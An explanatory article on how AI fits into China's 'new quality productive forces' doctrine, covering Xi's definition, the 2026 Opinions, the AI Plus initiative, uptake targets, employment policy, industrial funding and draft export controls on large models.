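# AI as "new quality productive forces" in Chinese policy

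## What "new quality productive forces" means and how AI came into it

"New quality productive forces" (新质生产力) is a term in Chinese economic policy for production that grows through new technology and better organisation rather than through more labour, capital and land. Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party and president of China, introduced it in September 2023. Six months later Premier Li Qiang listed it first among the government's tasks for 2024. In October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a policy document on it. Xi's January 2024 definition of the term did not include AI, but officials now call AI a "core support" of the doctrine.

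The China scholars Breslin and Ren found that English-language outlets were still using both "new productive forces" and "new quality productive forces" in 2024. The shorter version leaves out 质 ("quality"), the character Xi added to an old Marxist phrase.

### Productive forces and relations of production

In Marxist theory, productive forces are what a society uses to turn nature into things people need. Hu Ying's *An Analysis of the Subjects of Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2025) follows the standard division into three elements: labourers, the means of labour (tools and machines) and the subjects of labour (the things people work on). In a textile mill, these are the weaver, the loom and the yarn.

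Relations of production are the social side of the same activity, covering who owns the mill, how managers and workers deal with each other, and how people exchange and share out what the mill makes. Marx held that the productive forces develop first and that the relations of production must then adapt to them. He thought relations that no longer fit hold production back, and he expected such conflicts to end in political upheaval. Breslin and Ren cite his 1847 line: "In acquiring new productive forces men change their mode of production". His main example was the transition from feudalism to capitalism.

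The elements can also develop unevenly, and Hu gives two examples. The flying shuttle let British weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn, and the shortage led inventors to improve the spinning machine. In the early years of the People's Republic, some Chinese enterprises bought advanced Soviet equipment but left it idle because their workers could not operate it.

Chinese leaders use this theory to argue that as the productive forces change, the institutions around them must be reformed too. Xi's idea of new relations of production is fairly narrow, though. In his January 2024 speech he listed reform of the economic and scientific systems, a "high-standard market system", freer movement of production factors and more opening to the outside world. He did not mention changing who owns the means of production, which Marx considered central.

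### Xi's definition

Xi defined new quality productive forces on 31 January 2024 at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership. He described them as an advanced form of productive forces, led by innovation, that departs from the traditional path of growth and is characterized by high technology, high performance and high quality. The Party journal *Qiushi* later published the speech, in English as *Advancing New Quality Productive Forces Is Essential and a Key Priority* (2024).

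He then named three sources: revolutionary breakthroughs in technology, new ways of allocating production factors (labour, knowledge, technology, management, capital and data), and the deep upgrading of industries. The result should be a leap in all three Marxist elements (labourers, means of labour and subjects of labour) and in how producers combine them.

The definition ends with a test from outside Marxism: a large rise in total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. The official English is weaker than the Chinese here, because it makes raising total factor productivity read as one more aim beside upgrading the three elements, while the Chinese calls it the 核心标志, or "core marker", of new quality productive forces. CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Accelerating the Development of New Qualitative Productive Forces*, which prints the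 official Chinese summary beside a translation, translates this as "core sign". The official translators also translate 生产力 (productive forces) as "productivity" in parts of the definition, but only total factor productivity, a different term in Chinese (全要素生产率), refers to a statistic.

Xi followed the definition with five tasks:

- promote scientific and technological innovation, especially original and disruptive work
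- carry the results into industry, old industries included
- move to a green model of development
- reform institutions so that the relations of production fit
- change how the country trains, recruits and rewards skilled people

### When AI enters

Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics' study reader for staff, *理论学习参考* (2024), reprints the *People's Daily* reports of each early step, so readers can follow the Chinese wording from one report to the next.

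Xi toured the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang, an old centre of heavy industry, from 6 to 8 September 2023. There he called for pooling scientific resources to lead the growth of emerging and future industries and to "accelerate the formation of new quality productive forces". The report of the visit does not contain the word AI (人工智能), though it mentions digital technology in a passage on farming. Most accounts date the term to this visit, but Xi later traced the idea to a series of provincial visits that began in July.

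AI and "new quality productive forces" first appear close together in the report of the Central Economic Work Conference, the yearly meeting that sets economic policy, held on 11 and 12 December 2023. The first work item for 2024, building a modern industrial system, opens with disruptive and frontier technologies and the development of new quality productive forces. Two sentences later, it calls for faster development of AI, alongside the digital economy. The conference did not explicitly link AI to new quality productive forces.

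The Politburo speech came seven weeks later. Neither the Chinese summary in the *People's Daily* nor the English text of the full speech mentions AI. The closest Xi came was to refer to the digital economy and data as a production factor. The omission doesn't mean he thought AI unimportant, since he named hardly any particular technology (seeds and farm machinery are exceptions) and the December conference had already made AI a priority. But it matters for interpreting the doctrine, whose definition would stay the same if a different technology were leading.

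At the Two Sessions in March 2024, the government brought new quality productive forces and AI into one programme. Li Qiang's work report of 5 March made modernising industry and speeding up the development of new quality productive forces the first task of the year. Under that task, in the part on the digital economy, Li announced an "AI Plus" initiative (人工智能+) to use AI across industries. Xi spoke about new quality productive forces three times during the meetings. He told delegates from Jiangsu province that regions should develop them according to local conditions. He told military delegates that new quality productive forces and "new quality combat capabilities" should each help advance the other, and he asked for better coordination of major projects in intelligent technology.

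Premier Li explicitly linked AI to the term within days. Mo (2024), in *Premier calls for promotion of AI*, reported that on 13 March Li visited the technology company Baidu, a chip-equipment maker, a testing zone for self-driving cars and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. At a meeting afterwards, Li called AI an important engine for developing new quality productive forces and asked for more computing power, better algorithms and more use of data.

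### AI as worker or as tool

Once AI belonged to the doctrine, theorists had to place it among the three elements. Two of them disagree about where it goes.

Shi Jianxun (2024), of Tongji University in Shanghai, takes the wider view in the lecture *Strategic Significance of Accelerating the Development of New Quality Productive Forces*. Shi describes the labourers of the new productive forces as "digital-intelligent workers", who include people who learn fast and handle new technology well, but also AI, digital twins of humans, and robots that interact with people. Shi also says that sensors, automatic assembly lines and 3D printers become new means of labour as AI advances, and that data and information join the subjects of labour. In this account, AI is at once a worker, a feature of the worker's tools and a user of the new raw material. Shi does not develop the idea of AI as a worker very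 far, and the lecture's later advice on labour is about universities, vocational schools and training people.

Hu, a professor at the School of Marxism of Sun Yat-sen University, argues that only humans can be subjects, meaning those who can know the world, act on it and set the goals of the work. In Hu's view, the subjects that develop new quality productive forces are therefore producers, consumers and government, all made up of people. Technology counts as a productive force only once labourers have mastered it and combined it with their own work. Intelligent tools store knowledge that society as a whole has produced and enter production as "constant capital".

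Much of the disagreement depends on the term "constant capital", Marx's name for machinery and materials, which pass their existing value on to the product but add no new value. In his theory, only living labour creates new value. A Marxist who counts an AI system as a labourer must therefore accept either that a machine creates value or that some labourers create none. Hu avoids this problem, but the same article grants that people may one day hand all material production over to intelligent tools, and that with AI the productive forces begin to move and improve by themselves. If so, setting goals is nearly all that still separates the subject from the tool.

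Whether AI counts as a worker or a tool has practical consequences. If an insurer replaces its claims clerks with software and AI is a worker, the firm has upgraded its labourers, which is one of the leaps in Xi's definition. If AI is a tool, the firm has bought better equipment, and upgrading the labourers still means training people, as it did for the factories with idle Soviet machines. The distinction also affects who can claim the proceeds. A tool's earnings go to its owner, so on Hu's account the spread of AI raises a question about the relations of production. Hu discusses this only briefly, remarking that platform work creates jobs and makes labour relations less stable.

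Official language is closer to Hu's. In an interview published by Xinhua, *国家发展改革委有关负责人就《关于发展新质生产力的意见》答记者问* (2026), an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning ministry, called skilled people "the most active and most decisive" subject in developing new quality productive forces. Hu had used almost the same words about labourers a year earlier. But the official was answering a question about personnel policy, not AI, so the remark shows how officials habitually talk and is not a ruling on the dispute.

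### The October 2026 Opinions

For three years the doctrine was set out only in speeches, meeting reports and passages in wider plans. On 9 October 2026, the official news agency Xinhua published the full text of the "Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces" (*中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见*, 2026). China Daily's *Top-level policies to boost new quality productive forces* (2026) calls it the first systematic policy document on the concept. The Central Committee and the State Council issued it jointly, so it binds both Party and government officials. It is an instruction to ministries and local governments, but it does not have the force of a statute. The English-language press, beginning with China Daily's *China issues guidelines on developing new quality productive forces* (2026), translates 意见 ("opinions") as "guidelines".

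The document has a general preamble and then 19 numbered measures in five parts, which repeat the tasks of Xi's 2024 speech in the same order.

| Task in Xi's speech | Part of the Opinions | Measures | Where AI appears by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific and technological innovation | Scientific and technological innovation | 1–5 | Measure 5: AI to change how scientists do research |
| Industrial innovation through science and technology | Integration of scientific and industrial innovation | 6–10 | Measure 10: AI Plus |
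| A new, green model of development | Innovation in the mode of development | 11–13 | None |
| Institutional innovation | Innovation in institutions and mechanisms | 14–17 | Measure 15: governance of AI and biology |
| New mechanisms for talent | Innovation in talent mechanisms | 18–19 | None |

One measure is thus devoted to AI, and two others mention it in a sentence or less. Related items, such as computing networks, robots and "embodied intelligence" (AI that controls a physical body), appear under other measures. The closing part assigns coordination, theoretical research and monitoring to the NDRC and the office of the Party's top economic commission.

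The NDRC official gave three reasons for issuing the document now: to turn Xi's statements into a guide for action, to direct work under the five-year plan that began in 2026, and to correct mistakes that local officials had made in the doctrine's name. One mistake was believing that only emerging and future industries count. To prevent this, the Opinions distinguish 质态, the quality of production, from 业态, the form of business in which it appears. A steelworks can therefore qualify if it produces in a new way, and by the same reasoning a company does not qualify merely because it sells AI.

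The strongest official statement on AI is in The Beijing News' longer version of this interview, *国家发展改革委有关负责同志就《关于发展新质生产力的意见》答记者问* (2026). Asked why the Opinions give such prominence to AI Plus, the official called AI the "core support" for developing new quality productive forces and building a modern industrial system. The official said that AI creates new products, such as driverless vehicles and humanoid robots, and helps existing industries upgrade. The phrase "core support" does not occur in the Opinions. Xinhua left the question about AI out of its shorter version.

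### A new theory or a new name

Chinese officials present the doctrine as an advance in theory. In *聚焦推动高质量发展 加快发展新质生产力*, Zhang (2024), writing as a deputy head of the State Council's Development Research Center, describes it as a theoretical innovation that grew out of China's practice and develops the Marxist theory of productive forces. Xi also said in the January speech that high-quality development needs a new theory of productive forces to guide it. Breslin and Ren think outsiders should take the wording seriously, because to a Marxist, new productive forces mean a new kind of economy, not just a change of priorities within the old one. They are a little surprised that Xi chose the term, because in Marx new productive forces bring down the existing political order.

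The other reading is that Xi has renamed a policy that was already in place. Brookings' *Unleashing “new quality productive forces”* dates that policy to December 2005, when the government published a long-term plan for science and technology and began to turn from general market reform back towards technological goals. Sixteen state-funded "major projects" accompanied the plan. In 2010 the government picked seven "strategic emerging industries", and in 2015 it launched Made in China 2025, an industrial plan with targets for self-sufficiency and market share. The drafters of Made in China 2025 were already worried about dependence on imported core technology, and Xi told the Politburo in 2024 that this dependence had not fundamentally changed.

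Brookings nevertheless finds three things new:

- The name is openly Marxist, where earlier programmes had neutral, technocratic titles. This sets Xi's programme apart from the market-minded reform era and underlines the Party's leading role.
- The goal is disruptive breakthroughs in industries that barely exist yet. Earlier programmes aimed mostly at mastering technology that others had already developed.
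- A "new national system" is to mobilise state, university and company resources from the centre, under a Party commission for science and technology.

Some of these hold up better than others. The vocabulary is less new than the title suggests, since the government's 2016 innovation strategy, which Brookings quotes, already referred to raising "social productive force" through technology. The NDRC official also traces the doctrine back to the older Party slogan that science and technology are the primary productive force. The emphasis on disruption was clear in early 2024 but has softened. Original and disruptive research is still measure 1 of the Opinions, but the part on industry begins with upgrading traditional sectors such as mining, chemicals and textiles. The new national system has lasted best. The December 2023 conference named it in the sentence right after new quality productive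 forces, and measure 2 of the Opinions calls for using it in work on core technologies. Brookings acknowledges that the term is older than the doctrine.

On policy instruments, then, the case for continuity is stronger than the case for change. As a theory of growth, the doctrine adds little to what economists outside China have long held, that a country cannot keep getting richer just by adding labour and capital and must also become more productive. Brookings reads the reference to total factor productivity as an acknowledgement of that conventional economics. Xi does add a different standard of success, which is growth in total factor productivity. Officials could judge Made in China 2025 by market shares and by how many components Chinese firms made at home, and a programme can meet such targets while wasting a great deal of money. Raising total factor productivity by spending alone is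 much harder. The Opinions repeat that standard in their section on general requirements, but give no figure or date for it.

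## What the doctrine asks of AI development

Xi's definition uses a large rise in total factor productivity as its test, which shapes what officials want from AI. Productivity rises when a mine, a hospital or a parts factory produces more with the people and equipment it already has, so a new model is not enough by itself.

The AI industry is also too small to meet the doctrine's aims alone. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) puts China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about US$179 billion) in 2025, with more than 6,200 companies. China's yearly output had by then passed 140 trillion yuan, according to the outline of the government's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). Core AI is therefore less than 1% of the economy, and its share is probably smaller still, since such industry totals usually count sales rather than value added.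 If AI let the whole economy produce 1% more from the same labour and capital, the gain would be 1.4 trillion yuan a year, more than the size of the AI industry.

Officials put most weight on how widely companies and public services use AI. *“Artificial Intelligence +” Empowers the Development of New Quality Productive Forces*, a Chinese academic article written after the 2024 Two Sessions, lists three ways that using AI leads to growth: it makes production more efficient, lowers its cost and creates new value. This emphasis on use creates further priorities, because firms need models that work on their own tasks, affordable computing power, data from their industry, staff who understand the tools, and some protection if a trial fails.

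### The AI Plus Opinions

Li Qiang announced the AI Plus initiative in March 2024, but the State Council did not publish the full programme until 26 August 2025, in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The document states its aim in Marxist terms. AI is to bring "revolutionary leaps" in productive forces and "profound transformations" in the relations of production, and to speed up the growth of new quality productive forces.

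The changes in the relations of production are mostly organisational, such as people and machines working together, new company structures and new ways of running public services. Ownership comes up mainly in connection with data. The State Council wants clearer property rights in data and suggests paying data suppliers according to the value they contribute or giving them a share of the revenue.

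The programme covers six fields.

| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large scientific models, shared datasets, faster movement from research to product |
| Industry | AI in design, pilot testing, production and services; smart farm machinery; companies built around AI from the start |
| Consumption | Digital assistants and companionship apps; connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, wearables |
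| People's livelihoods | New kinds of jobs, AI skills training, virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, care for the elderly |
| Governance | AI in city management, government paperwork, public tendering, disaster warning and environmental monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries, a leading role for the United Nations in AI governance |

The link to productivity is much clearer in some fields than in others. AI Plus covers both self-adjusting production lines and companionship apps, but it is hard to see how the apps would help a country get more output from its labour and capital.

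Eight supporting measures cover models, data, computing power, conditions for developing applications, open-source software, skilled people, policy and regulation, and security. Under these measures, the State Council encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source work and supports companies that reward AI staff with shares and stock options. It also wants rules that tolerate failure when organisations try out new applications.

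The State Council set targets for three dates:

- **2027:** uptake of "new generation" smart devices and intelligent agents (software that carries out tasks for its user) exceeds 70%, and AI is deeply integrated with all six fields.
- **2030:** uptake exceeds 90%, and the "intelligent economy" is a major source of growth.
- **2035:** China has fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society.

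Uptake is the only goal with a number attached.

### What counts as uptake

The State Council did not define the uptake rate, which could be a share of people, households, companies or devices in use. If it is the share of people who own at least one smart device, China could reach 70% largely through people replacing their old phones, but 70% by 2027 would be very hard to reach if it is the share of companies that use agents in daily work.

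Chinese planners do define such rates elsewhere. The annex to an official plan for 5G shows how each percentage target is calculated. Personal uptake is the number of 5G phone users divided by the national population. Industrial uptake, which has a target of 45%, is the share of large and medium-sized industrial enterprises that use 5G in production or operations.

Provinces have copied the AI target without settling what it counts. Yicai's *吉林：到2030年新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率超90％* (2026) reports that Jilin's plan for 2026 to 2030 repeats the figure of over 90% adoption by 2030. The Chinese phrase adds 等 ("and the like") after devices and agents, so the list of products is open-ended. According to the research institute CCID (赛迪研究院), a series of national standards, GB/Z 177—2026, now defines what makes a device an AI device, grades its abilities and sets out how to test it. The standards were issued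 after the State Council had set its targets, and they don't specify whose devices to count.

Official figures published since then measure other things:

- At the end of 2024, about 250 million people, or one in 5.6, used generative AI, according to the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025).
- At the end of 2025, more than 30% of manufacturers with at least 20 million yuan in yearly main business revenue had adopted AI, according to Xinhua.
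- In December 2026, Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) gave an NDRC figure of more than 80% for the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries.

The last two figures may both be right, even though they seem to conflict. They are from different dates, and the 30% is a share of manufacturing firms, while the 80% could be a share of industries, or of business activities, in which at least some firms use AI. Xinhua doesn't define the 80% figure, so readers can't tell how much progress it represents. Neither figure measures how much a company uses AI, so a factory with one inspection camera would count as an adopter, just like a factory that AI runs from end to end.

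Some targets are easier to check. ChinaTechNews's *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026) describes a plan for the software industry that aims to have AI development platforms in more than 20,000 large software enterprises by 2028, along with 100 flagship agent applications. Anyone with the list of companies could count these, though they too measure adoption, not output.

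### From the five-year plan to measure 10

The plan outline made AI Plus part of national planning up to 2030. The term "new quality productive forces" appears in the title of its third part, on scientific and technological self-reliance. Most of the policy on AI is in the fourth part, on "Digital China", where chapter 12 covers computing power, models and data, chapter 13 covers applications, and chapter 14 covers rules for data and AI. That part's introduction promises a revolutionary leap in productive forces, much as the AI Plus Opinions did. Chapter 13 says that China should seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) in the industrial application of AI.

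The government's 2026 work report called for "new forms of the intelligent economy". People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) notes that this slogan had not appeared in a work report before, although the State Council had used "intelligent economy" in its 2025 targets. In the AI Plus Opinions, the term means an economy in which people and machines work together and AI connects one sector with another, so it covers far more than AI companies. According to CCID, the work report also called for faster promotion of smart devices and agents, which ties the slogan to the uptake targets. The Politburo had also taken up the slogan by early August, the *Economic Daily* reported in *人工智能扎根千行百业* (2026).

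Measure 10 of the October 2026 Opinions condenses all this into four sentences. Two cover use, and call for AI to transform traditional industries, for wider use of connected electric cars, AI phones and computers, and humanoid robots, and for pilot bases and "high-value application scenarios" suited to each region and industry. Another calls for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology and an efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data. The last covers risk. The text Xinhua published sets no uptake target, and it classes cars and humanoid robots with phones as "smart terminals".

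On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, described the government's three-level plan for carrying this out, as reported in Zhu Yanran's *密切关注人工智能对就业影响，发改委明确应对举措* (2026) for the business outlet Yicai. For single tasks, the NDRC will organise projects in mining, work at height and emergency rescue, where the work is dangerous, dirty or tiring. For whole industries, it will keep building pilot bases in manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare. For the economy at large, it will write sector plans and a guide that classifies application scenarios. Zhou Yifei's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) reports that at the same event the NDRC said it and other departments had released a first list of 136 major projects for trying out new technologies and products. The list is not limited to AI.

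### From pilot base to factory

A pilot base (中试基地) is a place for testing a technology at an intermediate scale, after it works in a laboratory and before factories depend on it. Liu Zhenzhong, who heads the office for new quality productive forces at an NDRC research institute, says in Wallstreetcn's *中共中央、国务院：部署19项重点举措，全面实施“人工智能+”行动* (2026) that companies find AI hard to put into practice and expensive to try. He says a base lets developers improve it under real industrial conditions, so that each company does not have to pay for the same mistakes.

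Xinhua reports that China has more than 30 national bases. At one of them, in Jinan in the eastern province of Shandong, Inspur Yunzhou is building a site to test AI in industrial software for research and design, production control and business management. The base plans 20 demonstration scenarios, and its technical lead wants them to produce a model that others can copy. If this works, a factory would buy software that has already been tested and would have standards to check it against.

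People's Daily Online describes how an asphalt plant in the same province uses AI. The plant belongs to Shandong Chambroad Petrochemicals, and the article doesn't connect it to any pilot base. Experienced workers there used to inspect equipment by sound, touch, sight and smell. Whenever the raw material changed, operators had to watch the process for long periods and adjust the settings. The company then introduced TPT, a large model trained on time series, which are sequences of readings taken over time. TPT now sets production parameters automatically, predicts changes in key indicators and can correct abnormal conditions by itself. Manual operations in the control room have fallen by more than 80% and on-site workload by more than a third.

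These large changes are all in labour, and the productivity test also needs figures for output and capital. If wages are a tenth of the plant's costs, output stays the same, and a third less work means a third fewer paid hours, the plant would save about 3% of its costs, before the company pays for the model, sensors and computing. The gain could be larger, because People's Daily Online also mentions better quality and lower energy use, but it gives no figures for either. An 80% fall in manual operations could therefore raise productivity only modestly.

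Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and presented this example for the *People's Daily*, said that industrial AI turns human production experience into reusable model capabilities. In the terms of Hu's Marxist account, knowledge that belonged to the labourer has become part of a tool that the company owns.

### Workers

Xi's definition includes better labourers, but AI may leave some of them without work. Measures 18 and 19 of the October 2026 Opinions cover university courses that follow industrial demand, lifelong vocational training and an eight-grade skill system for industrial workers. The Opinions do not mention people who lose their jobs to machines. When the AI chapters of the five-year plan outline discuss AI's effect on employment, they mention only job creation.

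The State Council's General Office dealt with job losses two weeks after the Opinions, in separate guidelines that Yicai's *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (2026) reprints. They contain 18 tasks, and several would affect how companies introduce AI:

- AI should go first to jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill.
- Labour-intensive industries should be cautious about how widely and how fast they adopt it.
- Companies should consider a "buffer period", in which they warn affected workers before a large rollout and help them move to other work.
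- Officials who review AI projects in fields with market-access rules should assess the risk to jobs if the effect could be large.

The General Office only "encourages" companies to set up buffer periods, so an employer that skips them breaks no rule. The requirement for job assessments is stricter, but it applies in full only to projects in those fields. Elsewhere, officials are to carry out the assessments "in light of actual conditions". The guidelines also include promises of training and prompt payment of unemployment benefits to those who qualify.

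All this conflicts with the main aim. If wide use turns AI into a productive force, caution in labour-intensive industries delays the gains where the most people work. The productivity test does not help officials weigh caution against wider use, because total factor productivity, as economists usually measure it, counts only the labour that firms use. A worker who is laid off and stays unemployed drops out of the calculation, so the figure can rise even though that person produces nothing.

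Chinese experts differ in how they see AI's effect on jobs. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) quotes Wang Song, a lecturer at the Central Party School, on the "Engels' pause", the decades of early industrialisation in Britain when output grew but wages barely rose. Wang attributes such pauses to the relations of production that form around a technology rather than the technology itself. The doctrine rests on this Marxist argument, but Wang's remedies are mild: sharing the gains, harmonious labour relations and support for small firms. The economist Cai Fang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, considers the effect on jobs highly uncertain and wants institutions in place before it arrives. Wei Qijia, a researcher at a centre under the NDRC, goes further and suggests regulating job losses that bring no benefit to society.

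Evidence on new jobs is thin. Xinhua cites the recruitment platform Maimai, where new AI-related postings rose by 789% in the first seven months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, but gives no starting number. It also describes the demand as for specialists, so an asphalt plant operator may not be able to fill those posts.

### Applications or general AI

Commentators often say that China wants useful applications and leaves general AI (systems that can match people across most intellectual work) to American companies. Official targets support this view. The State Council set numerical targets for the uptake of devices and agents but none for how capable Chinese models should be. Xi called for an "application-oriented" approach at a Politburo session in April 2025, and Wang Ruomeng said in November 2026 that practical use should drive technical innovation. In Xinhua's account, the previous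 stage of Chinese AI centred on prototypes, pilot projects and contests between large models. Zhu Keli, founding dean of the China Institute of New Economy, told the agency that 2026 to 2030 is the critical period for large-scale use. Zhu expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to move first, and warns against a rush in education, healthcare and government.

The same policies, however, include research goals well beyond applications. The State Council wants basic AI theory, new model architectures, work on several technical paths at once, better AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. The plan outline lists AI first among the fields for strategic research programmes, and chapter 12 explicitly includes a request that developers "explore" paths towards general AI (通用人工智能).

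That reference may not mean much. "Explore" (探索) is a weak verb in Chinese planning, and the same paragraph uses a stronger one, "accelerate breakthroughs" (加快突破), for basic theory and core technology. The Chinese term for general AI can also refer more loosely to general-purpose AI. The October 2026 Opinions do not mention general AI, and their sentence on basic theory is standard wording that repeats a passage from the Party's 2025 recommendations for the five-year plan. The preface to *实体经济和数字经济深度融合发展报告（2025）* (Cao, Ling and colleagues, 2025) quotes the same passage.

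Some Chinese analysts reject the choice between advancing frontier AI and applying it. Liang, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, describes frontier and disruptive technologies as the "core engine" of AI Plus in *'AI Plus' empowers the development of new quality productive forces* (2025). Liang wants market demand to drive breakthroughs in underlying technology, and says China's open-source models perform at the international forefront. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, reports progress on both worldwide. Its *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) describes a shift from AI that is "capable" to AI that is "useful", but also reports stronger base models and competition over computing centres that draw gigawatts of power.

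Chinese laboratories are more open about their ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that general AI was the company's main objective in AI. It is also DeepSeek's stated goal. Zhu Songchun directs a state-backed institute with general AI in its name, and the *People's Daily* still chose him to explain AI Plus to the public.

The common claim is accurate about the government's targets, but China has not given up on general AI. Officials expect applications and stronger models to reinforce each other. The State Council wants demand for new applications to prompt scientific breakthroughs, and the plan outline calls for developers to improve their models by using them in high-value settings. The doctrine gives no reason to value general AI for its own sake. Under its productivity test, a general system would be preferable if it raised output across many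 industries faster than specialised models could, and specialised models would be preferable if they did the same work more cheaply. The planners have not chosen between them, and chapter 12 calls for general-purpose and industry-specific models to be developed side by side.

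## Industrial policy for AI and its effect on productivity

The Chinese government supports AI mostly with instruments it also uses for chips, robots and new drugs. The October 2026 Opinions cover five that matter for AI: central mobilisation of research, state investment funds, tax relief, national projects led by companies, and a market for data. The text Xinhua published contains no budget for any of them.

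### How the state directs research and money

The "new national system" revives a practice that Brookings traces to the years after the Sino-Soviet split of 1960, when Soviet technical advisers left and Beijing organised its own technological effort from the centre. Xi made the term prominent in a speech in May 2021. A Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, now coordinates the work, and the Ministry of Science and Technology probably carries out its decisions. National laboratories and innovation centres work with state-owned and private companies, an arrangement the economist Barry Naughton calls a "consortium" system. In 2024 Brookings judged that this cooperation was still largely aspirational, because most of it depended on local leaders who had to reconcile competing interests.

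Measure 2 of the Opinions also calls for policies to help new products find buyers by supporting the first unit or batch, since few factories want to be the first to rely on an untested machine.

Government investment funds work like venture capital, using money from public and private investors to buy shares in young technology companies. Beijing began promoting this model in 2014 with a national fund for computer chips. According to Brookings, the funds led to widespread corruption and arguably missed the state's technological goals, but many were still operating in 2024 and the government had recently launched another chip fund, worth $40 billion. That fund is not specifically for AI, though AI developers depend on chips.

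Measure 16 calls for more "patient capital", meaning money whose owners can wait years for a return. A laboratory that needs eight years to develop a new chip, for example, can't easily use a loan that it must start repaying in the first year. The measure calls for long-term investors to invest early in small companies and to favour "hard technology" (硬科技). It also encourages banks to design suitable loans and calls for technology bonds, insurance and easier stock-market listings.

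Tax relief leaves more of the choice to companies. A company normally deducts its research costs from its taxable profit once, but Chinese rules let it deduct an extra percentage of those costs. For example, if a company spends 10 million yuan on research, an extra deduction of 100% saves it 2.5 million yuan at a tax rate of 25%. Measure 4 calls for a higher percentage but does not specify it. An AI start-up without profits gains nothing from the deduction in that year, so it needs investors more than tax relief.

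Measure 4 also lets companies turn their own research into national projects if it meets a strategic need, and supports private companies in leading major national research tasks. Under Measure 5, officials are now to plan the research and commercial use of such projects together from the start, and check at the end whether anyone uses the result. Universities are to license inventions to smaller firms on a "use first, pay later" basis.

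The data market is meant to give AI developers access to data that other organisations hold. If a hospital group wants to sell scans to a company that trains diagnostic software, both need to know who has rights to the scans, what the buyer may do with them and who shares the proceeds. Measure 9 calls for rules on ownership, trading, distribution and protection, and measure 14 calls for a single national market. Measure 9 also continues "East Data, West Computing", a programme that builds data centres in western China to serve the richer east.

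### From slogan to provincial spending

Central government documents set the direction, but local governments put up much of the money and choose many of the sites. Local governments also need something new to build because, as China Daily points out, investment in property and infrastructure brings diminishing returns. A computing centre or a robot factory creates local activity and shows Beijing that the province is following national policy.

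This leads to duplication even when each province acts sensibly. Suppose the country needs four new computing centres and ten provinces each build one. Every province gets construction work and hopes to attract customers, but together they build six centres too many. Xi reportedly raised the problem in July 2025, when he asked whether every province should be pursuing AI and computing power.

Several passages in the Opinions treat duplication as a risk. Under Measure 1, officials should avoid it when they plan research facilities. Under Measure 7, which lists robots among the emerging industries, regions should specialise according to their strengths and avoid "involution" (内卷), the official word for wasteful competition in which many firms or provinces crowd into the same industry. These passages show that leaders are worried, but the Opinions give no figures for idle data centres or surplus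 robot makers, so readers cannot tell from them how much money provinces have wasted.

Some duplication may also be worth its cost, since rival companies push each other to improve and the state does not have to guess the winner in advance. Brookings attributes China's dominance in solar power, wind power, batteries and electric cars to a similar but much less systematic industrial policy. That record is a good reason to expect strong Chinese AI companies, but it is weaker evidence about productivity, because a country can spend too much to become the leader in an industry.

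### The brakes in the Opinions

The general requirements and the closing part of the Opinions tell local officials what not to do:

- **Build the new before scrapping the old (先立后破).** A province should not shut a working steel industry because it hopes for an AI industry.
- **No bubbles.** Officials must not let money drift away from the real economy or chase projects for their size.
- **No hollowing out.** New industries must not leave gaps in the industrial base.
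- **No misuse of policy.** Officials must not break the rules on policy support in the doctrine's name, for instance by claiming AI subsidies for an ordinary property project.
- **Liability.** Officials answer for "major losses" that result from blind investment or from everyone rushing into the same field.

Liability is the strictest of these, but the Opinions define neither "major losses" nor "blind investment". It also applies only after the money has been spent, and an official may have changed posts by the time a data centre proves useless.

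Punishing fund managers for losses also conflicts with patient capital, because early investors in small technology companies must expect most of them to fail. The AI Plus programme calls for rules that tolerate failed trials. A manager who fears punishment may instead choose companies that other state funds have already backed, which looks safer for the manager but adds to the crowding that the Opinions are meant to stop. The outcome depends on whether investigators punish bad results or only careless decisions, which the Opinions do not specify.

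### Export controls on large models

A week after Xinhua published the Opinions, the government proposed limits on exporting AI technology. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), which the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued on 16 October, would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The notice is based on China's foreign trade law and does not mention new quality productive forces.

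The technical limits are in an annex. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that the draft restricts exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Exporters of restricted technologies need a licence. The draft bans exports of some other technologies outright, including AI that generates and mutates malicious code, but only restricts exports of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities.

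The controls apply when restricted technology itself moves from China to another country, not when foreigners use it online. The ministry's explanation, as Xinhua reported it, distinguishes these cases:

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online access through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software) | Outside the controls |
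| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| A model already released as open source | Outside the controls |
| A new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Other local installation abroad | Licence required |

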